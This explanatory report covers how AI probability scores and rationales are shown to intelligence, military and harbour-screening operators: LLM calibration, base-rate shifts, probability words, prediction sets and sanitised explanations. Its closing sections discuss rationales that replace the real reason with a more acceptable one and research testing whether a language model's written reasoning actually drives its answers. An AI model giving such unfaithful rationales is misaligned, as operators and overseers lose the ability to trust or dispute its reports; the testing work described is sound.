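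A model's calibration also depends on the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of mathematical proofs. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model on the test, but its ECE was 0.27.

Sánchez used the task closest to an intelligence analyst's work: models search a folder of financial documents and combine what they find. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers, but about 81% of those were right. When Claude Fable 5 stated 90% or more, its average confidence was about 5 points above its accuracy. The test has 41 questions, each run three times, and its author works for the company that built it. Its automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong, which makes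 the models look more overconfident than they were.

When Sánchez supplied only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for all 123 of its answers. An organisation could lower these figures to about 83%, the model's actual accuracy, but an analyst would still have little idea which answers to check.

Developers can train a model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B almost never stated a confidence below 50%, even when it was wrong. Reinforcement learning alone, which rewards a model for good outputs, barely corrected this because a model that rarely states a low number is rarely rewarded for doing so. They therefore first trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence, then rewarded it for both correct answers and accurate confidence. ECE fell from 34% to 9% on mathematics, the subject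 of the training, and from 47% to 18% on other tasks. ECE on mathematics was higher, at 16%, when a model trained this way could answer only "low", "medium" or "high".

On tasks outside mathematics, the initial training alone cut ECE from 47% to 25% but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Confidence therefore moved closer to actual accuracy on average but became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

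None of these tests involved an opponent trying to deceive the model, and all had answers that the researchers could check. They mostly measure whether an answer is right. The figures are a reason for operators to treat a language model's stated confidence as a raw score that needs correction on held-out cases from their own work.

### When contraband becomes rarer

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains to military readers the assumption that new cases resemble the held-out ones. In a harbour, this assumption can fail even if the system and the smugglers' methods stay the same.

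Suppose the share of vessels carrying contraband falls from 5% to 1%, but smuggling vessels and clean vessels each receive a given score as often as before. In the worked example, the system gave a 70% rating to 21 of 50 smuggling vessels (42%) and 9 of 950 clean ones (0.95%). Of the next 1,000 arrivals, 10 carry contraband and 990 are clean. The system will give a 70% rating to about 4.2 of the smuggling vessels and 9.4 of the clean ones, so the true probability that a vessel with that rating carries contraband is 4.2 / 13.6, or about 31%.

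The same correction works for any score if one uses odds:

new odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

= 7/3 × (1/99) / (1/19) ≈ 0.45,

which is again a probability of about 31%. This is below the 40% threshold, so the officer should let the vessel pass. The screen still shows 70%, and if she believes it, she will expect an inspection to save 1.5 units when it actually loses about 0.45. Until someone corrects the display, only vessels rated 78% or higher are worth inspecting.

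An increase causes the opposite mistake. If contraband rises to 10% of vessels, a vessel rated 24% has a 40% chance of carrying it, and officers will wave through vessels rated between 24% and 40% that they should search. The harbour can easily correct the ratings once it knows the new base rate, but finding that rate is harder.

### Missing outcomes

Officers would soon notice a fall this large. At 50 vessels a day, they would inspect about 14 vessels rated 70% in 20 days and find about four shipments instead of the expected nine or ten. Smaller errors take longer to detect. To estimate the true share to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, the harbour would need to inspect about 320 vessels with that score. At the original rate of 30 per thousand arrivals, that would take seven months, during which smuggling might change again. A system that warns of war may never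 accumulate enough confirmed cases for such an estimate.

The harbour also learns outcomes mainly for vessels it inspects. With the calibrated display, officers search the 30 vessels rated 70% and find 21 shipments. The other 29 shipments get through unrecorded. If developers treat every uninspected vessel as clean, smuggling appears to affect 2.1% of arrivals instead of 5%. A model retrained on these records would give even lower scores to the kinds of vessel that officers already ignore, and those scores would seem correct when checked against the records.

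One remedy is to inspect some low-scoring vessels at random. Of the 970 vessels below the threshold, 29 carry contraband, so searching 50 of them would cost 100 units and find one or two shipments on average. That is a large addition to a total cost of 205, and one or two finds would provide little information about fishing boats in particular. But without such inspections, the harbour can't tell whether a displayed 2% is accurate.

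Random checks are harder to arrange in war, because an army can't strike targets at random to find out which ones its software mislabelled. It could use a second sensor to check a random sample of both accepted and rejected detections, provided the second sensor doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Even then, some outcomes would remain disputed, like the identity of the men in the Syrian vehicle.

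### Smugglers who adapt

The base-rate correction assumes that the evidence stays as strong as it was, but smugglers have a reason to weaken it. Suppose contraband remains at 5%, and half of the 21 smuggling vessels that used to be rated 70% start keeping their transponders on and move into the bottom group. The top group now has about 10.5 smuggling vessels and the same 9 clean ones, so its true rate is 54%. The true rate in the bottom group rises from 2% to 3.2%. The display still shows 70% and 2%, and adjusting for the base rate won't correct these figures because the base rate hasn't changed.

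The officer should still inspect the top group, since 54% is above the threshold. If three-quarters of these smugglers adapted, the rate would fall to about 37% and she should no longer inspect it. An adversary can also lower the rate by adding honest ships to the group, for example by paying their crews to switch off their transponders. The system should therefore give recent outcomes more weight than old ones, although using only recent cases would leave it fewer to learn from.

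### What should accompany the number

The display should specify which event a probability refers to. "70% risk" could mean that the vessel carries contraband, that an inspection would find it, or that an analyst would call the voyage suspicious. These events have different probabilities, and the record applies only to the one the harbour measured. A language model's confidence can also refer to different events. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which is about whether it can solve the question, from its confidence afterwards, which is about whether its particular answer is correct.

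A probability also needs a stated period. If unrest has a 10% chance of starting in any given month, independently of earlier months, the chance that it starts within a year is 72%. An analyst who sees either figure without its period could badly misjudge the urgency. For the harbour, the period is a single arrival, and the score should expire if the vessel leaves and returns.

The record behind the number should include how many cases it rests on, when they occurred and how officers chose which ones to inspect. "21 of 30 inspected vessels with similar scores since January carried contraband" lets the officer see that the 70% is approximate. With 30 cases, the true share could plausibly range from about 50% to 85%. The display should also give the base rate it assumes, so that she can notice when that rate is out of date.

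Finally, the officer needs a warning when a vessel is unlike past ones. Stadelmann and colleagues note that a model will produce an output even for an input far from anything in its training data, where its error may be very large. Developers can look for such cases by measuring how far a vessel's data lie from past records, or by training several models and checking whether their outputs differ. Stadelmann and colleagues caution that these techniques require expertise and computing power, that commercial systems often don't include them, and that models can still give wrong outputs with high confidence.

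A full display might read: "70% chance that an inspection on this arrival would find contraband. 21 of 30 inspected vessels with similar scores since January carried it. Assumes that 5% of arrivals carry contraband. Few past cases resemble this vessel." The last sentence gives the officer a reason to rely less on the 70%. The harbour may prefer not to show why the vessel is unusual, because that information, like the system's trouble with fog, could help smugglers.

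## Should operators see a number, a word, a range or a set of options?

A percentage with its record, its base rate and a warning takes several seconds to read, and many organisations prefer a word such as "likely". A system could also show a range, such as 50% to 85%, or a short list of possible answers. A good format conveys what its author meant, loses little accuracy and is quick to read.

Readers can badly misunderstand a probability expressed in words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

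### Seven words for probability

Intelligence agencies now tie words for probability to numbers. The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British list, the Probability Yardstick, is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

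| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
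| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The American bands share endpoints, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, and 50% falls in one.

A word can also suggest the wrong decision. At the costs used earlier, the harbour officer should inspect any vessel with more than a 40% chance of carrying contraband. In American terms, a vessel at 25% and one at 42% are both "unlikely" to carry any, which sounds like a reason to let both pass, but the officer should inspect the one at 42%.

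Official definitions of probability terms work only if writers and readers follow them. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of phrases, leave out some of the official ones and may use others differently from the guidance. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by Dhami and Wallsten, as evidence that readers can't reliably tell whether "high confidence" means closer to 70% or 90%. One contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls the American seven-point scale cumbersome and argues that it rarely suits a quick email or phone call to a customer.

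PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a number could make them look too precise. That worry is reasonable for an analyst's view of a foreign leader's intentions, but it applies much less to a harbour system whose 70% comes from counting past inspections.

With a number beside the word, as in "likely (about 60%)", the reader doesn't have to remember what percentage the word stands for. Friedman and colleagues recommend this format. A harbour could test it by showing half of its officers the word alone and half the word with its number, then asking everyone to write down the percentage they think is meant. If the answers are scattered only among those who saw the word alone, the number is worth including.

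### The cost of rounding and of misreading

Suppose the system gives a vessel a calibrated probability of 62%, but the officer reads it as a different one. Her expected Brier score rises by the square of the difference, just as it does when the stated probability is miscalibrated. If the screen shows "likely" and she assumes the middle of the American band, 67.5%, her score rises by 0.055², or about 0.003. If she takes "likely" to mean 80%, it rises by 0.18², or about 0.032. In this case, the word does little harm if she knows which band it stands for.

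The threshold determines whether the error changes her decision. If an inspection costs 3.5 units today and a missed shipment still costs 5, the threshold is 70%. An officer who reads the word as 67.5% lets the vessel go, which is the right decision and has an expected cost of 3.1 units. One who reads it as 80% inspects, which costs 0.4 units more on average.

Friedman and colleagues measured the loss from rounding on a much larger scale. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The 380 questions were about events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers moved each forecast to the middle of its band and calculated how much the Brier score rose. Their average results were:

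| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official US bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% each year | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

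Friedman and colleagues stress that even the official bands consistently lose accuracy, though the loss is tiny for most forecasters. Three bands, like the customs labels of low, medium and high, lose much more. The percentage increases for superforecasters are huge partly because their original scores were very low, and the median increase with three bands was 55%. Still, users lose more from rounding when the source is more accurate.

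The official bands did better on average than equal ones because they are narrow near 0% and 100%. The lowest of seven equal bands runs from 0% to about 14%. In a harbour where most vessels are rated at 2%, a reader who took the midpoint of that band would think these vessels were more than three times as risky as they are.

The study measures how much accuracy is lost by using bands if every reader assumes the midpoint. It did not test how people read the words or make decisions with them, which is an important limit for display design because real readers could lose more accuracy. It also covers only forecasts, made on average 76 days before the question closed, not judgements about the present, such as what is in a ship's hold.

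Whole percentages may be more precise than necessary. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%, though forecasters could choose any whole number. A harbour could use steps of 5% in the middle of the scale and smaller steps near 0% and 100%. The coarser steps would also give outsiders a little less information about the model.

### "59 percent hostile"

*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks article by a military pilot and a data engineer, describes an imaginary soldier on patrol with a small drone. His tablet warns that three men are approaching from a kilometre ahead and gives a 59% chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers three options: investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike.

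Some soldiers would probably treat 59% as a coin toss and others as close to certain, though this claim rests on experience, not an experiment. The second mistake is worse. Reading a calibrated 59% as 100% adds 0.168 to the expected Brier score, while reading it as 50% adds 0.008. A soldier who reads it as 100% ignores a 41% chance that the men are not hostile.

If the men turn out to be harmless, he may decide that the software is broken and stop using it. The writers compare this to the 2016 US presidential election, when Donald Trump won and many people concluded that forecasts giving him about a 30% chance had failed. They want soldiers to learn basic statistics, and units to have specialists who can explain the software.

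Training won't help if the number is ambiguous. The 59% could apply to the group or to each man. If it applies to each man and their chances are independent, the probability that all three are hostile is 21%, and the probability that at least one is hostile is 93%. The paper also explains 59% as the share of cases in which the group "will be deemed hostile", which isn't the same as being hostile.

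A word would not fix any of this, because "likely" covers 59% and 75% on both official scales. A better display would read, "Of 100 groups like this one, about 59 include at least one armed fighter and 41 do not." This defines the event and makes the 41 hard to overlook. A 59% chance can justify sending the drone for a closer look, but it is nowhere near enough to justify a strike, because a mistaken strike does far more harm than an unnecessary look.

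### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability of an event, while analytic confidence is how well founded the estimate of that probability is. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, most people would put the chance of a fair coin landing heads at 50% and have high confidence in that estimate. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, taking into account the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

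Confidence is most useful for deciding whether to look for more evidence. Suppose two vessels are rated at 70%, one based on inspections of hundreds of similar vessels and the other on a single tip. A phone call could establish whether the tip is sound. If it is, the second vessel's probability rises to 95%, and if not, it falls to 20%. The tip has a two-in-three chance of being sound, so these outcomes average 70%.

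At the original costs of 2 and 5, the officer would inspect either vessel without further evidence, at a cost of 2 units. She can phone for more evidence about the second vessel but not the first. If she phones, she has a two-in-three chance of inspecting the vessel at a cost of 2 and a one-in-three chance of letting it go at an expected cost of 1. The average is about 1.67, so the call is worth making if it costs less than a third of a unit.

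Readers often take "confidence" to mean likelihood. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's election. The assessment included a guide to the official probability words but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Most readers would probably conclude that the National Security Agency thought this less likely.

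To prevent this, Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence system, reported that the rule had not ended the confusion. One reason is that the same factors affect both ratings. According to the paper, it is nonsensical to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia and then express low confidence in that judgement, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty.

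This overlap can lead an officer to count the same weakness twice. A calibrated 70% already allows for the chance that the tip is false. If she sees "low confidence" beside it, halves the figure to 35% and lets the vessel go, she loses 1.5 units on average.

AI developers use "confidence" for the probability that a model's answer is right, while intelligence analysts use it to describe the evidence, so an analyst could misread "90% confidence" on a display. The display should call the number a "probability" and describe the evidence separately. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976, according to an article published by the CIA. It put percentages in two of its main product lines and used letters to rate the source material, but later dropped the scheme.

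A range expresses the same uncertainty in numbers. If the officer has to decide immediately and every value from 50% to 85% seems equally plausible, she should act as she would on the midpoint. If she can wait, the range helps her decide whether to gather more evidence. More evidence of the same kind is unlikely to change her decision if the whole range is above her 40% threshold, but a range of 20% to 60% crosses it, which is a reason to make the phone call. For quantities such as arrival times, she usually needs the range itself, because a patrol boat crew that has to meet a ship between 14:00 and 18:00 can't plan around 16:00 alone.

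### How a prediction set works

Some questions have many possible answers. If a camera catches a distant vessel in bad light, the software could list the types it might be. A prediction set is such a list, built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual method, conformal prediction. With 99 past vessels and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

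1. Take 99 held-out vessels of known type.
2. For each vessel, subtract the probability that the model gave to its true type from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new vessel, list every type with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every type to which the model gives at least 15%.

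If the model gives "trawler" 92%, the officer sees only "trawler". If it gives "trawler" 48%, "coaster" 33% and "tug" 12%, she sees "trawler or coaster", so a longer list means the identification is less certain.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new vessel could have appeared anywhere among the 99 old ones. The score of its true type is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model's own probabilities aren't calibrated. The assumption fails if a smuggler disguises a coaster as a trawler.

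The 90% is also an average over all vessels. If four-fifths of the traffic is large ships, whose sets contain the right type 97.5% of the time, and the rest is fishing boats, whose sets contain it only 60% of the time, the overall figure is still 90%. It is easy to miss that the level describes the method's success over many cases, not the probability for one case. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives a medical example with the set {B, D} at a 95% level and interprets it as a 95% probability that this patient has B or D. Raising the level makes the sets longer, and at 100% they include every possible answer.

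Sets don't help the officer decide whether to inspect. If a set lists every answer with at least a 15% chance, a vessel with a 20% chance of carrying contraband and one with an 80% chance would both produce the set "contraband or clean". *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) criticizes sets more generally, calling the best way to use them "underdefined". The officer doesn't know how likely each listed answer is, so she can't weigh the probabilities against the consequences of each choice.

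### Do prediction sets help people choose?

How much a set of options helps depends on how well the operator can pick the right answer from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users, one who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set and one who picks from the set at random. If every set had two options and 90% of the sets contained the right answer, the first user would be right 90% of the time and the second 45%.

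Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people recruited online. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, named the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified what a name in a sentence referred to. They worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with conformal sets that included the correct answer about as often as the three answers. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with the three fixed answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers.

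Sets helped most when they contained only one answer. They didn't consistently save time, and people without any help were fastest on the emotion task. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on that task, so participants would have done better by always accepting it. The model alone was also more accurate than people with sets on the naming task. Participants never saw the model's probabilities, so the trial doesn't show whether a set would be better for a harbour than a calibrated number.

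Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They asked 600 people to label images from 1,000 categories with no help, with the model's top answer and its score, with its top ten answers and their scores, or with a conformal set. The model's own scores became unreliable on distorted images.

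For ordinary images, sets reduced accuracy compared with the lists with scores. In one group of easy images, the model's top answer was always right, but the sets contained almost 20 labels on average, so they mostly added wrong answers. Sets did better on images that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost. In the hardest of these groups, the top answer was right for one image in ten, the top ten answers included the right one for two in ten, and the set included it for nine in ten. Those sets contained about 91 labels on average.

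People took slightly longer with sets or ten-answer lists than with one answer or no help. They were willing to pay about the same amount for each display, so a harbour that only asked its officers which one they valued could miss a difference in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also describe a smaller trial by Babbar and colleagues in which people reported more trust in sets than in single answers. That trial had 15 people per group, too few to show whether sets made people more accurate.

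Designers could go further and make the operator choose from the set. Zhang and colleagues report that Straitouri and Rodriguez found this restriction can improve accuracy when the model is well calibrated. But *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites later work on how the restriction can harm people who would have been right without the system. If the set leaves out the true answer, an officer who recognises the vessel can't enter it. In a harbour where smugglers disguise their boats, she should be free to enter an answer that isn't in the set.

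### Choosing a format

For repeated yes-or-no decisions whose past results have been measured, such as which vessels to inspect, a number is the best starting point. It loses the least accuracy, and an officer can compare it with a threshold that changes from day to day. Over a radio or in a short message, "likely, about 70%" takes only a moment longer than "likely" and is much harder to misunderstand.

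An analyst judging a foreign government's intentions has no such record. Most forecasters lose little accuracy by using seven defined words, each printed with its probability range, and the words don't imply much precision. The analyst's confidence in the evidence belongs in a separate sentence.

Prediction sets suit identification if the operator can examine the object and the list is short. An officer with a few seconds can use "trawler or coaster", but she can't do much with a list of 91 ship types. When the list is long, the software could report that it can't identify the vessel and request another picture.

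## What can a rationale say when sources and methods are left out?

Whichever format the harbour chooses for its probability, the officer also needs reasons she can compare with what she already knows, for example that the vessel stopped for repairs. Intelligence agencies have long had to justify a judgement to readers who are not allowed to know where it came from, so their rules are a good starting point for deciding what an abstract rationale should contain.

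### Reports with a tearline

ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* defines a tearline as a portion of a report that gives the substance of a more secret report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. A police force that can't receive the full report may still receive the tearline. Authors may leave out, among other things, details of covert action, information that a foreign government has restricted, and anything that would identify a source. But the facts and judgements in the tearline must be consistent with the original. For example, an author who leaves out an informant can't change "probably" to "possibly" or attribute the information to a satellite.

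Readers can request a tearline, explain what they need it for and propose wording. The agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one, and it must justify a refusal. A harbour could copy this by giving officers a standard rationale for every vessel and a way to ask for more.

Some tearlines also include a rating of the source's credibility. When an agency passes on an unevaluated threat against a specific American target, it must label the source "potentially credible" if it has grounds to think so, and "undetermined" if it knows too little to judge. If its view of the source changes, it must tell the recipients. A harbour display should likewise alert officers when a tip turns out to be false, because one may already be on her way to the ship.

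ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* strongly encourages analysts' reports to include a short statement about the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most, and where they support or contradict each other. Sanitised copies should keep this information where possible, modified if necessary. The agency also has to keep the full report on file with its tearline version, so that someone with clearance can compare them later.

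### Eight things a rationale can contain

ODNI's analytic standards, which also define the seven probability terms, require analysts to cover most of the items below. The right-hand column describes the harm that could result if a smuggler sees each item.

| Content | Example for a vessel | What the officer can do with it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | Tracking data and outside reporting | Work out which of her own facts are relevant | What the harbour collects |
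| Independent lines of evidence | Two strong, one weak | See whether a single mistake could undo the advice | How closely the harbour is watching |
| Source reliability | "Potentially credible" | Decide whether to check before acting | How well placed the source is |
| Reasons for and against | For: odd movements. Against: clean past inspections | Weigh them against what she sees on board | Which behaviour lowers a score |
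| Key assumption | The tracked vessel is the one now at the berth | Check the hull number | How to confuse the tracking |
| Missing information | No tracking for part of the voyage | Ask the captain about that part | Where the sensors are blind |
| Leading alternative | A stop for repairs | Look for signs of repair work | Which cover story to prepare |
| What would change the assessment | Confirmation of the repairs | Make the phone call that matters most | What to forge |

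The number of independent lines of evidence matters because it is easy to count one source twice. Suppose the usual chance of contraband is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each report multiplies the odds by 4. Two independent reports raise the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%, so at the original costs the officer should inspect. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds are 4 to 19, or about 17%, and she should let the vessel go. The phrase "two reports" would be accurate in both cases, so the rationale should count only lines of evidence that could fail separately.

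A reliability grade is more useful with a reason, but the reason can help someone identify the source. ODNI lists factors such as a source's access, motivation and expertise, the age of the information and the possibility of deception. "The source had direct access to the cargo" would help the officer a great deal. But if 50 people work at the port of loading and four of them handled that cargo, that sentence would narrow the list of suspects from 50 to four, while the grade "potentially credible" alone would not narrow it.

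The last two rows of the table are probably the most helpful to an officer about to go aboard, but they leak information in much the same way as the counterfactuals described earlier. If smugglers learn that a repair invoice lowers the score, they will carry one. The harbour can reduce this problem by choosing evidence that officers obtain themselves, such as a call to a known repair firm, which is harder to fake than a document the captain hands over.

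### What a cyber planner needs to know

The US Army has approached rationales from the operator's side. In 2014 Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory published the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which divides what a person should know about a software agent into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is trying to do and what it perceives, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 what it expects to happen and how likely that is. For the harbour system, these might be:

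1. "Screening for contraband, with tracking data up to 06:00."
2. "The vessel's movements do not fit its declared voyage."
3. "An inspection has a 70% chance of finding contraband. The cargo will probably leave the port within three hours."

These levels are kinds of information, not degrees of secrecy, and the harbour can make each more or less detailed. The third level is easy to forget in a rationale that only explains a score. It is fairly safe to show because the captain already knows when the cargo will leave.

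*Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes a system for teams that defend military networks. The software acts as a junior analyst to a human planner. It searches reports of past attacks, suggests which group was responsible and predicts the group's next step. The planner has to defend the results to a commander, so she needs the main factors, assumptions and uncertainties in a form she can repeat.

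An earlier stage of the project used more than 20 interviews with cyber teams and others to work out her needs at each level. She would want to know which incidents the software had included, why it considered another network similar to hers, what distinguished one suspected attacker from another, and where the next attack might come. The researchers listed uncertainties separately, including the chance that attackers had disguised their activity. When ten specialists reviewed mock-ups of the screens, they repeatedly asked for a way to correct the system's information. They pointed out that network maps are often out of date and that some alarms go off every time a machine starts up.

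The team also considered explaining a decision tree's answer by listing the 11 attack techniques that had led to it, such as "network sniffing". The list was accurate, but they judged it too hard for novices. Instead, they showed the known attack groups that most resembled the observed pattern, with the distance to each group as a confidence score. They chose this explanation for readability, but it also hides which techniques the defenders had detected.

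The simpler explanation gives a distance rather than a probability, so the planner can't compare it with a threshold until someone calibrates it. The method behind it also identified the right group less often, in 93% of simulated attacks compared with 98% for another method the team tried. The team had not yet tested either explanation on people, so the project shows what planners ask for but not whether it improves their decisions.

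### Reasons that an operator can dispute

The British research centre CREST, which the UK's security and intelligence agencies partly fund, has published guidelines for explaining AI advice to analysts. CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* recommends that explanations include relevant causes and features, suit their audience, allow the user to take part and, where necessary, help the user act. It also separates three ways in which a feature can be relevant. For the vessel, they might look like this:

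| Level of relevance | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Some features tend to occur together | "Transponder silence, slow speed and late arrival." |
| Belief | There is a reason why they do | "Vessels that meet another boat at sea often show this pattern." |
| Policy | The belief justifies an action | "Search the hold before the crew unloads it." |

Many rationales only name the features behind the advice. An officer who reads "The route and the paperwork are unusual" has to guess why those features matter. A rationale that states the system's belief, such as "The movements would fit a transfer at sea," is more useful because she can dispute it, for instance by pointing out that a repair boat would produce the same pattern. It can also reveal less than a detailed list of features. This example includes no threshold and doesn't mention the transponder.

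Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, argue that most systems only try to persuade users to accept the machine's view. They want users to be able to challenge that view too, by disputing the facts ("that was a different ship") or their relevance ("it was having its engine repaired"). They also warn that people can mistake a correlation for a cause. A screening model has usually learned only that certain features often accompany contraband, so a careful rationale would describe a pattern as one that "has often accompanied" smuggling, without claiming that smuggling explains it.

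In *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves*, Baber describes explanation as a conversation about how different answers reflect different preferences and outcomes, rather than an account of how the software produced its answer. This suits a secretive organisation because options and consequences are usually less sensitive than sources, but a conversation involves more answers, and each one can reveal something sensitive. One compromise is to let the officer enter "repairs confirmed" and see the new probability. This gives her the figure she needs for her decision without showing her the full list of weights. The harbour can log these requests and allow them only for vessels that have arrived.

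### One vessel at three levels of detail

Suppose a vessel's 70% probability of carrying contraband comes from four pieces of evidence. A tip multiplies the odds of contraband by 10, the vessel's movements at sea by 5 and a paperwork discrepancy by 1.1, while two clean inspections this year multiply them by 0.8. Together they multiply the odds by 44, as in the earlier example of the detour. The harbour could describe this evidence in three ways.

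| Reader | Rationale | What it adds | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner coastguard | "70% chance that an inspection on this arrival would find contraband. Two strong lines of evidence and one weak one." | The advice does not depend on a single report | Several things have drawn attention to this vessel |
| Harbour officer | The text above, and: "Mainly outside reporting, potentially credible. Also movements that would fit a transfer at sea. The paperwork matters little. Against: clean inspections this year. Leading alternative: repairs at sea. If the repair firm confirms them, about 30%." | A call worth making, and a warning not to be reassured by tidy paperwork | Somebody reported the vessel, the harbour tracks movements, and roughly how much they count |
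| Cleared reviewer | "A contact at the port of loading named the ship (×10). Transponder silent for six hours, with a second boat alongside on radar (×5). Cargo weight differs from the manifest (×1.1). Two clean inspections (×0.8)." | A way to check the shorter versions | The informant, the radar's coverage and the weights |

The officer's version solves most of the earlier problem with the detour. If the second boat belonged to a repair firm, the movements no longer count as evidence of smuggling. The odds fall by a factor of 5, which lowers the probability to about 32%, and she should let the vessel go. Someone reading the coastguard's version couldn't discover this. The reviewer's version would add little to her decision.

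"Outside reporting" is the most sensitive phrase in the middle row. It could cover informants, partner agencies and calls from the public. A smuggler who sees it learns little if it appears for half of all flagged vessels, but if it appears once a month, he will start asking who knew about that voyage. The harbour should therefore check how often each phrase would appear before adding it to the display, and merge the rare ones into broader categories.

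### Leaving out a reason or replacing it

An honest abstraction drops detail, while a rationalisation replaces the real reason with a more acceptable one. To protect the informant, the harbour might display "flagged for unusual paperwork". The phrase is true, because the paperwork is slightly unusual, but the system would still give 68% without the paperwork and only 19% without the tip. An officer who discovers that a clerk mistyped the cargo weight would reasonably conclude that the reason for the flag no longer applied, and would wave through a vessel she should inspect.

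The rationale "Mainly evidence that this screen cannot describe" would protect the informant about as well as the false one, and the operator would know that the clerk's mistake doesn't settle the matter. Even an organisation that cares only about catching smugglers therefore has a reason to avoid the false rationale, whether or not it owes its operators that honesty.

For a simple model like this one, software can produce an honest abstraction by rule. It groups the inputs into broad categories, adds up how much each category moved the score, and prints the categories in order of effect. The method is less dependable when inputs interact, as they do in most neural networks, because the contribution of one category then depends on the others. It can't be used when a language model writes a rationale to go with an answer, so the harbour then has to test whether the rationale reflects what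 produced the advice.

### Three tests

The most direct test of a rationale is to remove a reason it cites and see whether the output changes. Every vessel has a route, so testers replace an unusual route with an ordinary one and run the system again. They should also remove reasons that the rationale didn't mention. The paperwork rationale in the example above fails both tests, because the score hardly changes without the paperwork but falls sharply without the tip.

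This test can miss a reason that influenced the advice. If a system flags every vessel linked to a tip or a suspicious radar contact, a vessel linked to both stays flagged when testers remove only one. They have to remove both at once to see their influence.

Language models need to be tested over repeated runs because the same question can produce different answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut short a Claude model's written reasoning, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model from different points in its reasoning to find out which sentences affect its answers. If the model flags a vessel in 90 of 100 runs that keep a sentence and in 88 of 100 runs that replace it, the sentence probably had little influence, even if it sounds important.

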